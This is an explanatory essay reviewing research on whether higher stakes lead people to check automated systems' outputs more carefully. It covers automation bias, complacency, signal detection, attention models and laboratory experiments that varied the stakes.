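# Do high stakes make people check automated systems more carefully?

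## The claim that high stakes make people check more carefully

Many organisations have a person review an automated system's output before acting on it. A radiologist reads a scan that software has already marked, a loan officer sees a computed credit score before deciding, and a programmer reads code that an AI model wrote. The reviewer is meant to stop wrong outputs and let correct ones through. Examining every output closely is too expensive, so organisations often decide what to check by the amount of money involved, for example by requiring a signature only for large payments.

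Requiring a person to sign off on large sums relies on that person to check them closely. This assumes the stakes account, the view that people check automated outputs more carefully, and so catch more errors, when errors would lead to greater losses. The stakes are how much the reviewer, the employer or a third party loses if the reviewer accepts a wrong output. Checking means looking at evidence other than the machine's output before accepting it, for instance by opening the patient's file or redoing the sum. Researchers measure checking by the information people open, the time they spend or where they look. Time is the least precise measure, since people can also spend it rereading the output.

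The claim is appealing because it describes what a sensible person would do. Suppose an output is wrong with probability p, a check would expose the error with probability q, accepting the error would cost L, and the check costs c. Checking is worthwhile when p × q × L is greater than c. If 2% of outputs are wrong, and a check exposes half of the errors and takes five dollars' worth of time, checking is worthwhile once the loss exceeds $500. Jackson's *Are Knowledge Ascriptions Sensitive to Social Context?* draws on psychological research for the same idea, that people put effort into gathering evidence where accuracy matters most. In one type of experiment it describes, volunteers judge whether dots on a screen drift left or right, and earn money for each correct answer within a fixed period. They slow down and get more answers right when a wrong answer brings a four-second time-out. Rival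 explanations of checking emphasize other factors, such as how reliable people expect the machine to be or how much effort a check takes.

### What people think checking should depend on

Some of the clearest evidence that ordinary people share this reasoning comes from a philosophical dispute over the word "know". *The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) describes a 2012 study in which the philosopher Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student named Peter has to proofread his paper before he knows that it has no typos. People asked for more rounds of proofreading when Peter could lose his place at college over a single typo. According to Jackson, people given a similar story about a climber's rope wanted an average of two inspections when the climber would hang one metre off the ground and three when she would hang a hundred metres up.

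The result has mostly held up. *Stakes, Scales, and Skepticism* (Francis, Beaman and Hansen, 2019) used six stories, each with four levels of stakes. In one, a medical researcher named Elaine follows a checklist to make a vaccine, and the consequences of a mistake range from one volunteer getting something like a cold to a hundred volunteers dying in agony. The 109 participants said that Elaine needs to consult her checklist more often as the stakes rise, and they answered similarly for the other stories. In the two stories about lives, however, the number of checks they thought necessary levelled off before the stakes reached their highest level.

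Francis and colleagues also described what Elaine had already done and asked 97 people whether she *knows* that she is making the vaccine correctly. The stakes made no difference in any of the six stories. Porter, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, found the same split across 17 populations in 11 countries. Stakes affected how much evidence people said a person needs, but not their verdicts about who knows. They conclude that people's beliefs about when to credit someone with knowledge differ from their practice. If a stated standard fails to predict a verdict that takes no effort to give, it is a poor guide to whether someone will do extra checks when busy.

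Buckwalter and Schaffer (2015), in *Knowledge, Stakes, and Mistakes*, object that the typo question contains the words "has to", and that everybody agrees the cost of an error affects what a person has to do. They replaced "knows" with "guesses" and "hopes" and got the same pattern of answers. Jackson replies that participants probably read all three versions as the question about knowing, since only that one makes sense. Francis and colleagues also asked how many times Elaine can consult the checklist and *not* know, which avoids "has to", and participants still gave higher numbers when the stakes were higher. The dispute matters a lot for a theory of knowledge but little for the stakes account, because even on Buckwalter and Schaffer's reading, participants were reporting how much checking they think a situation demands.

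Two other philosophers, Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, came closer to measuring behaviour by letting people take back a claim. Participants imagined saying that they knew something, then learned more about the situation and chose whether to stand by the claim. In the typo story, Shurakov reports, 5.9% of those who got no relevant news retracted, compared with 24% of those who learned that much was at stake and 58% of those who received evidence against the claim. Shurakov repeated the experiment with 600 people, using a story about whether a bank opens on Saturday, and again found more retractions when the stakes went up. High stakes therefore made some people less willing to stand by a claim, but about three quarters of those who heard about the stakes in the typo story still did, and retracting took only one click.

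Nobody in any of these studies proofread a paper. The answers show what people think checking should depend on, but the effect of stakes on what people do could be larger or smaller. Jackson suspects that such stories understate the effect in real life, because the characters are fictional strangers. They may also overstate it, because promising to check takes no effort. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) surveyed 475 people about monitoring automation. They wrote a heavy workload into many of their questions because they expected that, without some reason not to monitor, everyone would say they would monitor frequently.

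### Four links between the stakes and a caught error

For higher stakes to lead to more caught errors, four things have to happen in order:

1. The reviewer feels the stakes.
2. The reviewer checks more.
3. The checking exposes the error.
4. The reviewer acts on it, by rejecting or correcting the output.

Reading about high stakes is not always enough to make people feel them. In a later paper, *Bank Cases, Stakes and Normative Facts*, Pinillos argues that ordinary readers can learn that a couple will be in serious trouble if their money is not in the bank by Monday, and still not conclude that the couple should stop assuming that the bank opens on Saturday. When Pinillos added a sentence stating that conclusion, readers' judgements about who knows differed greatly between high and low stakes. Similarly, a reviewer might well see a large sum of money on a screen without concluding that the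 output needs some evidence behind it.

People can also try harder without making many fewer mistakes. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave 1,236 college students in Nairobi problems that often lead people into well-known reasoning mistakes. Very high payments for good answers raised response times by 40% but improved the answers slightly at best. The students weren't checking a machine's output, so the result applies to automation only by analogy. Effort helped more in the task with dots on a screen, because looking longer gave people more of the evidence they needed to answer.

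Researchers rarely observe the whole chain. Questionnaires about worry or responsibility give evidence of whether people feel the stakes. Logs of opened files and recordings of gaze show whether people check, but not whether the checking did any good. An experimenter who plants wrong outputs and counts the rejections measures only the end of the chain. If the count doesn't rise, the experimenter can't tell from the count alone which link failed. Incident reports start from an error that somebody missed, so they leave out the times when checking worked. The typo cases test none of the four links, though they do show how strongly people believe that stakes and checking belong together.

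Research on pilots and other operators distinguishes two kinds of error that result from automation bias, which is following a machine's cue, or the absence of one, instead of checking other available information. A pilot who follows an automated checklist and shuts down a healthy engine commits an error of commission. A pilot commits an error of omission by doing nothing when the autopilot drifts off its altitude without an alert, even though the altimeter shows the drift.

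*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) divides automation bias into two kinds, according to what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, the person never consults it. The paper's example is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice from the software raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. In strong automation bias, the person has seen the contrary evidence and follows the machine anyway. For this, the paper cites a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 cases, they dropped their own estimate for a conflicting one from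 the AI, and in 38 of those 67 their original estimate was better.

Higher stakes could plausibly help the students by making them look things up, but would not obviously help the pathologists, who had already looked. A frightened expert might trust the machine more. It is debatable whether this deference is bias, since an unsure expert may have good reason to rely on a good tool, and in the other 29 cases the switch improved the estimate. Jovchevski and colleagues answer that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system can do, however unsure the person feels. For the claim about stakes, the cause of the failure matters less than the fact that the reviewer had the evidence and did not act on it.

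Complacency is monitoring an automated system less often than its failures warrant. Merritt and colleagues find three elements in most definitions: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than they should, and performance suffers as a result. They also report the objection that diagnosing complacency only from a missed failure builds its supposed effect into its definition. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare how often people monitor the system with how often they should. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that the term overlaps with weak automation bias.

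### Catching more errors without checking better

Even a real rise in caught errors can be misleading. In an invented example, a reviewer goes through 1,000 outputs from a system, 20 of which are wrong. Then the consequences of an error become much more serious, and the same reviewer goes through a similar batch.

| | Lower stakes | Higher stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, of 20 | 4 | 8 |
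| Catch rate | 20% | 40% |
| Correct outputs rejected, of 980 | 49 | 147 |
| False rejection rate | 5% | 15% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer rejects or corrects, has doubled. The false rejection rate, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer rejects, has tripled. Over-reliance (accepting a wrong output) has fallen from 16 cases to 12, while under-reliance (rejecting a correct output) has grown from 49 to 147.

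Discrimination is how well a reviewer tells wrong outputs from right ones, as distinct from how readily they reject anything. Its usual measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), comes from signal detection theory, the mathematics of picking out signals from noise. Imagine that every output arouses some amount of suspicion. Among correct outputs the suspicion follows a bell curve. Among wrong outputs it follows a second bell curve of the same width, a little further up the scale. The reviewer rejects whatever lies above some cut-off. The measure d′ is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations:

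d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false rejection rate)

The function z turns a proportion into the point on a standard bell curve with that proportion of the area to its left. At lower stakes, d′ is −0.842 − (−1.645), or about 0.80. At higher stakes, it is −0.253 − (−1.036), or about 0.78.

The two curves are therefore almost exactly as far apart as before, but the cut-off has moved from 1.64 standard deviations above the average correct output down to 1.04. The reviewer now rejects outputs more readily but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The reviewer could have made this change by acting on slighter suspicions, without opening any extra files.

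Rejecting more outputs may still be good policy. Four more caught errors came with 98 more wrongful rejections, or 24.5 for each error, which is worthwhile if a missed error does a hundred times as much harm as a wrongful rejection. But a doubled catch rate isn't evidence that high stakes make people check more carefully unless we also count the correct outputs they rejected.

### Who bears the loss

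The calculation that made checking look sensible includes a loss, L, which could fall on the person checking or on someone else. In the typo case, the student who proofreads may have to leave college, and the climber inspects the rope she will hang from. If Elaine makes a mistake, however, the volunteers would die. Francis and colleagues found that people asked for more checks when the stakes were higher in both kinds of story. But they chose the stakes by intuition, and the stories differ in many other ways, so the results are not enough to tell whether a loss to oneself has more effect than a loss to others.

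In a workplace, the reviewer makes the effort of checking, but most of the loss from an error usually falls on the employer, a customer or a patient. The reviewer's own interest may even favour accepting the output. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools predict behaviour reliably but still preferred to use them, because doing so reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Doctors who depart from the recommendations of NarxCare, a system that guides prescribing in the United States, risk a reputation as "overprescribers" and possibly their licence. More serious personal consequences for being wrong therefore give these doctors a reason to follow the system, however much the patient stands to lose. Jovchevski and colleagues do not count such cases as automation bias, since the pressure comes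 from institutions and not from trust in the machine.

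## Theories of when people check a machine's output

A reviewer who bears only part of a loss has less reason to check than the organisation that bears the rest. Allowing for this adds one term to the earlier calculation. On a cost-benefit view, a reviewer should check an output when

p × s × L × d > c

The new term, s, is the share of the loss that falls on the reviewer, and d is the chance that a check exposes an error (written as q in the earlier formula). The other terms have the same meanings as before.

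In an invented case, the reviewer bears the whole loss (s = 1), a check catches half of all errors (d = 0.5) and checking takes $2 worth of time. One output has a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $1,000. Checking it saves $5 on average, so it is worth the time. Another output has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and an error would cost $10,000. Although the stakes are ten times higher, checking this output saves only 50 cents on average, so a sensible reviewer would not check it unless an error would cost more than $40,000.

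Reviewers probably often have good reason to check high-stakes outputs less. Engineers tend to test a system more thoroughly where its failures would cause serious harm, so the outputs with the highest stakes may also be the most reliable. An observer can't tell a reviewer who skips checks for this reason from one who is careless.

Reviewers can neglect checks in the same way when they bear only part of the loss. If a reviewer bears a tenth of the $1,000 loss, the first check is worth 50 cents to them but saves $5 overall, so they can reasonably skip it even though that is bad for their employer.

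The rule also has a threshold, so higher stakes change the decision only if they make a check worthwhile when it wasn't before. If the loss from the first output rises to $10,000, checking it is still worthwhile, as it was at the lower loss. An experimenter who raises the stakes may therefore see no change because people were already checking, or because even the higher loss was too small to justify a check. In practice, reviewers can also choose how much to check, and the same rule applies to each extra file, which takes time to open and has its own chance of revealing a problem.

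Reviewers also have to guess at p. A system that errs once in 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of producing 1,000 correct ones in a row. With $10,000 at stake, checking that system would be worth $5 an output, while checking one that errs once in 10,000 would be worth 50 cents. A reviewer who has seen 1,000 correct outputs cannot be sure which system they have.

### How often to look

Someone who approves payments can decide whether to check each one, but someone who supervises a power station or an autopilot has to decide how long to wait before looking again. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed a rule for this in 1970. In *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control* (1980), Moray extended it to people who watch several instruments.

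Each look costs something, so looking seldom keeps the cost per minute low. But readings go out of date, and after long enough an old reading is no better than a guess. Under Sheridan's rule, the operator should look again after the time T at which

V(T) − C/T

is greatest, where V(T) is the value that the last reading still has and C is the cost of a look. Suppose that a fresh reading is worth $4 a minute, that it loses its value steadily over 100 minutes, and that a look costs $1. With a steady decline, the best interval is the square root of C × 100 divided by the starting value, which comes to five minutes. If the stakes quadruple, so that a fresh reading is worth $16 a minute, the best interval is two and a half minutes. The operator should look more often, as the stakes account implies, but only twice as often.

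This assumes that the stakes rise for only one instrument. When there are several, Moray counts the chance of missing something important elsewhere as a drawback of looking at any one of them. If a fault anywhere in the plant would do more harm, both the benefit and the drawback of each look increase. If they increase in proportion, the best interval between looks stays the same. Telling operators that the whole job is critical therefore gives them little guidance about where to look.

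People can learn a good checking schedule with practice. In a 1960s experiment that Moray describes, John Senders and colleagues had people watch four voltmeters, whose needles fluctuated at different speeds, and press a button when a voltage passed a limit. Beginners looked in various patterns, such as clockwise round the dials. After several hours, they looked at each dial close to the mathematically optimal number of times, which is twice per cycle of the signal's fastest fluctuation.

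All four dials were equally important, though, so the experiment shows that people learn how often things change, but not whether they learn what matters most. They may also have learned less than it seems, because *Expectancy or Salience?*, a replication of Senders's experiments, found a large role for visible movement, which people understand almost instantly.

Participants in *Supervisory sampling and control* had to predict a fluctuating signal, and they paid both for each look at it and for inaccurate predictions. They tended to look too often, avoiding long intervals between looks even when the best strategy called for them.

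Moray was more worried about very rare events, warning that operators may treat a very low probability as zero and, as they gain experience, stop looking at the instrument altogether. In the checking rule, a p of zero makes the product zero, however large the loss. Learning theory leads to the same prediction, because people tend to stop looking when they never find anything important.

Practised operators also choose where to look largely without thinking. Senders found that the mathematical optimum matched pilots' eye movements better than the pilots' own accounts of them did. Telling operators about the stakes might therefore change what they say they do more than where they look. Moray suggested making the stakes explicit in training, but cautioned that trainees might acknowledge them without acting on them.

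Researchers also disagree about whether it is a mistake to watch a reliable machine less. Under the checking rule, a lower chance of error justifies less checking. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that it does not depend on how reliable the automation is. By that standard, participants whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently. Whether a researcher calls the same behaviour complacent or sensible can therefore depend on the model they use.

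### Stakes as one influence on attention

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed a broader model of where people look, called SEEV after its four terms: salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into software that simulates pilots and other operators. With a weight on each term, the model is

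probability of looking at a place = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how strongly something catches the eye, as a flashing warning does. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head to look at a place. Expectancy is how often the information there changes. Value is how much the task that uses the information matters, or how bad it would be to miss an event.

Value is therefore the term that represents the stakes. In one example from Gore and colleagues, avoiding a collision has a value of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has a value of 0.2. For each place a person might look, the software multiplies each task's value by the place's relevance to that task, then adds the results. The front window scores 0.50, and the two main instrument displays score 0.08 each.

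SEEV adds its terms, whereas the checking rule multiplies them, and the difference matters for rare errors. During a steady descent, a pilot can predict what the altimeter will show, so its expectancy in the software is zero, but a high value can still draw the pilot's eyes to it. Under the checking rule, an error with no chance of happening is never worth checking for, however serious it would be. High stakes could therefore give people some protection against rare errors if they behave as SEEV describes, but if they follow the checking rule, a machine's good record will cancel out the effect of the stakes.

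In the model, every place relevant to a task has value, including the display that shows the machine's own output. A more important task could therefore make a person look at that display more without consulting any independent evidence. A gaze recording is evidence of checking only if it shows where the extra looks went.

SEEV predicts gaze well overall. Wickens, Sebok and colleagues studied pilots in a realistic automated 747 cockpit and found a correlation of 0.85 between the model's predictions and where the pilots looked. But that figure reflects all the model's terms combined. The model could fit well because people look at things that change a lot, even if how serious it would be to miss something has little effect on where they look.

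Grundgeiger, Hohm and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure*, used a version of the model with only expectancy and value, which researchers treat as a standard for where experts should look. They tracked the gaze of 61 anaesthesiologists who were putting a simulated patient to sleep. The model fitted junior and senior doctors about equally well, and doctors whose gaze fitted it better noticed more of the clinically important changes.

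Overall, however, the doctors noticed little. While they inserted the breathing tube, they spent over 90% of their time looking at the patient and under 1% looking at the monitoring equipment. Meanwhile, the patient's heart rate fell from 74 to 51 beats a minute. Grundgeiger and colleagues did not vary the stakes, but their result suggests that concentrating on one critical task can keep people from noticing signs of trouble elsewhere.

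### Rival explanations

Several other theories could explain who checks and who catches errors. The table lists each with an observation that would distinguish it from the stakes theory.

| Explanation | What matters most | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes account | The loss from an error | With all else equal, a larger loss leads to more checking and more caught errors |
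| Expected reliability | How often people think the machine fails | Checking follows the machine's record, and a larger loss has no effect while the record stays the same |
| Effort | The time and trouble a check takes | Putting the evidence one click closer increases checking, and a larger loss does not |
| Accountability | Whether the reviewer will have to justify the decision | Checking rises when somebody will ask for reasons, even if the loss is trivial |
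| Rarity of errors | How often errors turn up | The catch rate falls as errors become rarer, even when people look for just as long |
| Shared responsibility | Whether other people also check | Adding a second reviewer reduces checking by the first, with the loss unchanged |
| Inability to see the error | Whether the evidence reveals it | A larger loss increases checking but not the catch rate, while better evidence increases the catch rate |
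| Habituation | How often the risk or prompt has come up before | A larger loss increases checking at first, and the effect fades with repetition |
| Defensive deference | Which decision is easier to defend | Greater personal consequences make reviewers reject fewer outputs, both wrong and correct |

Some of these factors are terms in the checking rule, so a person could respond to both them and the stakes. They are competing explanations when someone sees that people check high-stakes outputs more and attributes the difference to the stakes. A large payment usually comes with an auditor, a second signature and a longer form as well as a larger possible loss, and any of these could change what the reviewer does. To isolate the effect of the stakes, an experimenter has to change the loss and hold the rest constant.

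Research on trust in automation is mainly about how reliable people expect a machine to be. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, note that trust matters only when a person is unsure how the machine will perform and something is at risk. This doesn't imply that raising the stakes further makes people check more. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found that in a simulation of drone flights, an aid prone to missing problems drew people's gaze away from their other task.

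Trust research has been less helpful on whether people feel that the stakes are high. Kohn and colleagues match existing measures to the parts of a widely used model of trust, but they list no category of measure for one part, perceived risk. Researchers can therefore measure trust carefully without establishing whether participants felt that the stakes were high.

The effect of expecting a machine to be reliable is easy to confuse with the effect of errors being rare, since a reliable machine makes few errors. Expected reliability is a belief, which can change as soon as someone tells the reviewer that the system has a fault. The rarity effect is the rise in missed targets when targets seldom occur, and it can persist in people who are looking as instructed. An experimenter could separate the two effects by telling both groups in a study the same thing about a machine's reliability and planting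 more errors for one group. If the group with fewer errors checks just as much but misses a larger share of its errors, belief is not the explanation.

People may miss an error because checking takes effort or because checking doesn't reveal it, and these two problems also need different remedies. One loan officer may skip a check because the applicant's file is in another system, and a link to the file would help. Another may read the whole file and still miss the error, because it lies in how the software weighs the data. Higher stakes might persuade the first officer to open the file, but the second would only spend more time reading without finding the error.

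Shared responsibility can reduce checking even if nobody is lazy. Suppose a first reviewer catches 80% of errors in a system that errs once in 100 outputs. Only about 1 in 500 of the outputs that reach the second reviewer is then wrong. With a loss of $1,000 and the same figures as before, a second check saves about $1 and costs $2. The second reviewer is right to skip it only if the first actually checked. If the first reviewer also skips the check, expecting someone else to look later, both approve the output without checking it.

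People can leave checking to a machine, just as they can leave it to another reviewer. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe an early theory of trust in which users expect a system to be responsible for the job it was designed to do, and so put less effort into it themselves. Adding human reviewers may not solve this, since Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, report that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals.

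People can habituate to both a risk and the prompt that warns them of it. A reviewer who approves a million-dollar transfer every day without incident may come to find the sum ordinary. If people have habituated only to the prompt, changing its wording or appearance should restore checking for a while. If the risk no longer feels real, a new design will do little, but a near miss might make people careful again. People also ignore alarms that are usually false, but their expectations of the alarm's reliability explain this better than habituation does. Because habituation takes time, an experiment that lasts one afternoon could find a real effect of stakes that would disappear within a month at work.

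### When pressure favours the machine

Accountability seems likely to make people check a machine's output more carefully, since those who must explain a decision have a reason to gather evidence for it. It may also make them defer to the machine when following it is easier to defend than overruling it, as it is for doctors who risk a reputation as overprescribers if they depart from a system's recommendations.

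In an invented example, a reviewer looks at the evidence and thinks there is a 60% chance that the machine is wrong. Accepting a wrong output would bring two units of blame, because most colleagues would have accepted it too. Rejecting a correct output would bring five. The expected blame is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 for accepting and 0.4 × 5 = 2 for rejecting. The reviewer therefore accepts an output that they believe is probably wrong.

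Doubling both penalties doubles both totals, so the decision stays the same. This reviewer would reject the output only if they were more than 71% sure it was wrong. A check is hardly worth doing if it is unlikely to make them that sure, so the pressure discourages both checking and rejection. If the organisation punished missed errors more heavily than needless rejections, the same reasoning would lead the reviewer to reject outputs on slight suspicion. The effect of pressure therefore depends on which mistake people expect to be punished for more heavily.

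Counting both missed errors and wrongly rejected correct outputs can reveal when reviewers are deferring to a machine. As they defer more, they catch fewer of its errors and also reject fewer of its correct outputs, whereas both rates rise if they merely become more suspicious.

Drnec and colleagues write that automation bias and complacency both tend to increase under heavy workload and in "high consequence environments", where users often consciously decide to rely on imperfect automation. Neither of the two works they cite gives this claim much support. If it were well established, it would be strong evidence against the stakes account.

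*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment that first appeared as a technical report. The 32 students, who were paid nine dollars an hour plus bonuses, used a joystick to keep a moving target under control while watching a gauge and pressing a key if its reading left a safe range. Some had no help with the gauge, and others had an alarm that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to missing failures. Every group had both tasks and the same pay scheme, so the experiment compared kinds of automation error and didn't test the effect of higher stakes or a heavier workload.

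The participants also did not behave complacently. Those whose alarm missed failures accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases where it should have sounded. They had good reason to be alert, because Dixon and colleagues had told them what kind of error to expect and the alarm missed 32 of the 40 failures. False alarms impaired performance more than misses did. Participants whose alarm often sounded for nothing were worse at telling real failures from normal readings, with a d′ of 2.04, compared with 2.61 for those whose alarm missed failures and 3.03 for those with no alarm.

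The other citation is to Wickens and Dixon's synthesis of research on imperfect diagnostic aids. Drnec and colleagues also cite it, along with two other works, for the finding that most people keep using and benefiting from automation that errs up to about 30% of the time, as long as the errors are predictable. That finding concerns how reliable the automation is, rather than how serious the consequences are. People may plausibly rely on machines more when the consequences are serious, and defensive deference is one way this could happen, but testing the idea requires experiments that vary the consequences.

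## Experiments that raised the stakes and measured checking

Researchers have argued for decades that people treat automation differently when errors are dangerous, but few have tested this by varying the danger. One obstacle is that experimenters can't ethically put volunteers in a plane that might crash. Another is that raising the risk doesn't always raise the stakes. *How Can I Trust You* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025) uses the definition of risk from an international safety standard, which combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be. Only severity corresponds to the stakes, so an experiment that raises risk by making harm likelier doesn't test the effect of higher stakes.

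### Ways of creating a loss in a laboratory

Experimenters have tried several ways of giving participants something to lose.

| Method | What participants stand to lose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cover story | Nothing, since the loss falls on imaginary people | Participants may not feel the stakes |
| Lost time | An hour or so, if they have to stay longer or start again | The loss is an inconvenience, far milder than what a pilot or patient faces |
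| Money | Part of their payment | The sums are small |
| Virtual danger | Nothing physical, though a simulated fall can frighten them | The fear fades, and long sessions in a headset are exhausting |
| Visible hazards, such as heavy rain | Nothing physical | The hazards also make errors seem likelier |

Experiments that used a cover story to raise the stakes have produced conflicting results. In a 2010 experiment by Perkins and colleagues, participants planned a driving route with an automated aid, and they relied on it less when the story made the hazards along the way more serious. In 2012, Lyons and Stokes gave people a military navigation task with advice from both an automated tool and a human. Participants relied more on the automated tool when an attack was more likely.

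In the second result, participants may simply have been rejecting odd advice. The human adviser gave no reasons for the suggested route, which in the high-risk version always conflicted with the record of past attacks. Some researchers instead took the result as a sign that people turn to machines when they are in danger. Another limitation is that Lyons and Stokes varied the chance of an attack rather than the harm an attack would do.

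Ebinger and colleagues cite two other experiments whose results match Perkins's. In one, people followed automated suggestions less when wrong decisions had worse consequences. In the other, people playing a driving game took the wheel more often in extreme scenes, some with burning cars or corpses on the road. All four experiments measured whether people used the machine or followed its advice, so these results don't show whether people checked it. Kohn and colleagues treat checking as a separate act, which may come before a person accepts or overrides the advice. A person who relies less on an aid might have examined its advice closely or ignored it from the start.

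Experimenters can make the stakes more tangible by threatening to waste participants' time, because participants bear that loss themselves. In 2020, Sato and colleagues told one group that they would have to repeat the experiment if they performed poorly. This group felt substantially more at risk than a group that received no such warning, but they did not check more. The threat had no overall effect on their performance, their trust in the automation or how they divided their attention.

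### Checking a diagnosis at 70 metres

For a dissertation on trust and risk, Hösterey tried to make the danger feel more personal by developing a virtual-reality test in which people work at different heights and can fall if they make a mistake.

In the experiment on checking, 65 people wore headsets and operated a simulated transmitter station on another planet. They rode in a capsule the size of a small lift to a cloud of data that had frozen inside a tall mast. They had to reset it by hand after crossing a ramp, which meant walking across the laboratory floor. Six atmospheric conditions could destroy the ramp, and each required a different protective alloy. Participants could open readings of electricity, temperature, radiation and acidity to find out which condition they faced. If they failed to apply the right alloy, the ramp cracked, and anyone who didn't hurry back fell for a second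 and a half before the scene faded to white.

Participants did 32 of these tasks, in blocks of four that alternated between half a metre and 70 metres above the ground. The greater height made a fall look far more serious but did not make the aid or the ramp any less reliable. Unlike most of the cover stories, the experiment therefore changed the severity of an error without changing its probability.

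An automated aid helped with the diagnosis. For 31 participants, it narrowed the six harmful conditions to three, so they still had to open two readings to complete the diagnosis. The other 34 received an exact diagnosis and a recipe for the alloy. They could coat the ramp without opening any readings, although confirming the diagnosis took the same two. When the aid reported that the atmosphere was harmless, a full check took all four readings. Hösterey told everyone that the aid was very reliable but that they should always verify it for their own safety.

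Participants with partial help opened about the same share of the necessary readings at half a metre and at 70 metres. At half a metre, participants with a full diagnosis opened a smaller share than the partial-help group, by 0.94 standard deviations. At 70 metres they checked more, and the gap narrowed to 0.69. Decision times followed the same pattern, with gaps of 1.01 and 0.78 standard deviations.

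This is direct but weak evidence that higher stakes can increase checking when people are free to skip it. The narrowing of the gap was barely statistically significant for readings and just missed significance for decision time (p = 0.051). People with a full diagnosis also still checked less than the others at 70 metres, where a mistake would have made them fall, so the convenience of a finished answer still affected them.

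Participants rated the walk across the ramp as less risky at the end of the session than at the start, and the ratings fell most at 70 metres. As the aid kept being right, participants given a full diagnosis checked less and less at half a metre, but their checking declined much less at 70 metres. The difference in checking between the two heights therefore grew while the difference in perceived risk shrank. Perhaps 70 metres remained frightening enough to matter, or perhaps people had formed a habit of checking there. Thirty-two tasks are too few to tell whether such a habit would last through months of uneventful work.

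The aid's diagnoses were also always correct, so the experiment can't show whether the extra checking at 70 metres would have helped participants catch more errors. We don't know how they would have behaved after finding an error. They might then have checked as much at half a metre as at 70 metres.

Hösterey excluded three people as outliers because they never checked the aid at either height, despite instructions to do so. The published averages therefore leave out the most complacent participants, the people an employer would most want higher stakes to influence. All three were probably in the group with a full diagnosis, since the other group needed the readings to do the task. If so, including them would have reduced the average effect of height in that group by about 8%, which wouldn't overturn the result by itself.

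Height changed people's behaviour but not how much they said they trusted the aid. This matters because much research on automation uses ratings of trust to predict behaviour. In 2017, Chancey and colleagues threatened some participants with extra, unpaid time if they performed badly, and tested whether trust explained why people follow a reliable aid's signals more than an unreliable one's. Trust explained the difference only among participants under threat. Someone who distrusts a machine may follow it anyway when being wrong has no consequences.

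A later experiment by Hösterey supports the same conclusion. Only one of its trust measures, a single question, accounted for the link between a system's reliability and people's behaviour, and only under risk. Hösterey concludes that even under risk, trust ratings are a poor substitute for observing behaviour. These results are a reason to doubt questionnaires from low-stakes experiments. They don't show that people check more when the stakes are higher, since a stronger link between trust and behaviour would lead people who trust the machine to follow it more.

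### When a wrong answer costs money

In Hösterey's experiment, opening a reading took little time. Many workplace checks take longer, and Kohn and colleagues note that some researchers imitate this by adding a penalty for checking, such as a 30-second delay. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) instead charged participants money for checking in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*.

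In one experiment, participants chose which of several unmanned vehicles to send on a mission, with advice from a decision aid that was sometimes wrong. A wrong choice reduced their bonus, and by more on high-risk missions. They could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions, they used the calculator more and were more likely to reject wrong advice.

This is some of the best support for the stakes account. The participants themselves bore the loss, and the calculator gave them evidence other than the aid's recommendation, which they spent money to get. When the risk was high, they checked more and rejected more wrong advice, as the account predicts. The extra care had a drawback, as participants reported a heavier workload on high-risk missions.

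Loft and colleagues also varied how much the aid revealed about its reasoning. Participants who saw more of the reasoning used the calculator less, and their decisions were no more accurate. People who didn't see the extra detail took longer over high-risk decisions than low-risk ones, but those who saw it did not. The extra time is one sign that people are taking a high-risk decision more seriously, and an explanation that makes an output look well founded can evidently remove it.

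The same laboratory did not find the effect again when it changed the task. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) had 73 students make a similar choice between two vehicles, with a bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars. The screen labelled each mission "Low" risk in blue or "High" risk in red, and wrong choices on high-risk missions cost more of the bonus. The aid, called the Recommender, was right 80% of the time. On 50 of the missions, students could ask to see how it had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account.

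They asked for this information on 37% of low-risk missions and 40% of high-risk ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.10). The result is compatible with a small effect, but not easily with a rise of more than about ten percentage points. Higher stakes also made no difference to how often students rejected wrong advice or how well they told right advice from wrong.

The apparent difficulty of a mission did matter. Before seeing the advice, students rated each mission's difficulty from 1 to 10. Those who sometimes asked for the extra information rated the missions where they asked for it 5.5 on average, and the others 3.9. This suggests that they looked further when they doubted their ability to choose correctly, rather than when more was at stake. Personal habits mattered too, as twelve students never asked for the information and four asked every time.

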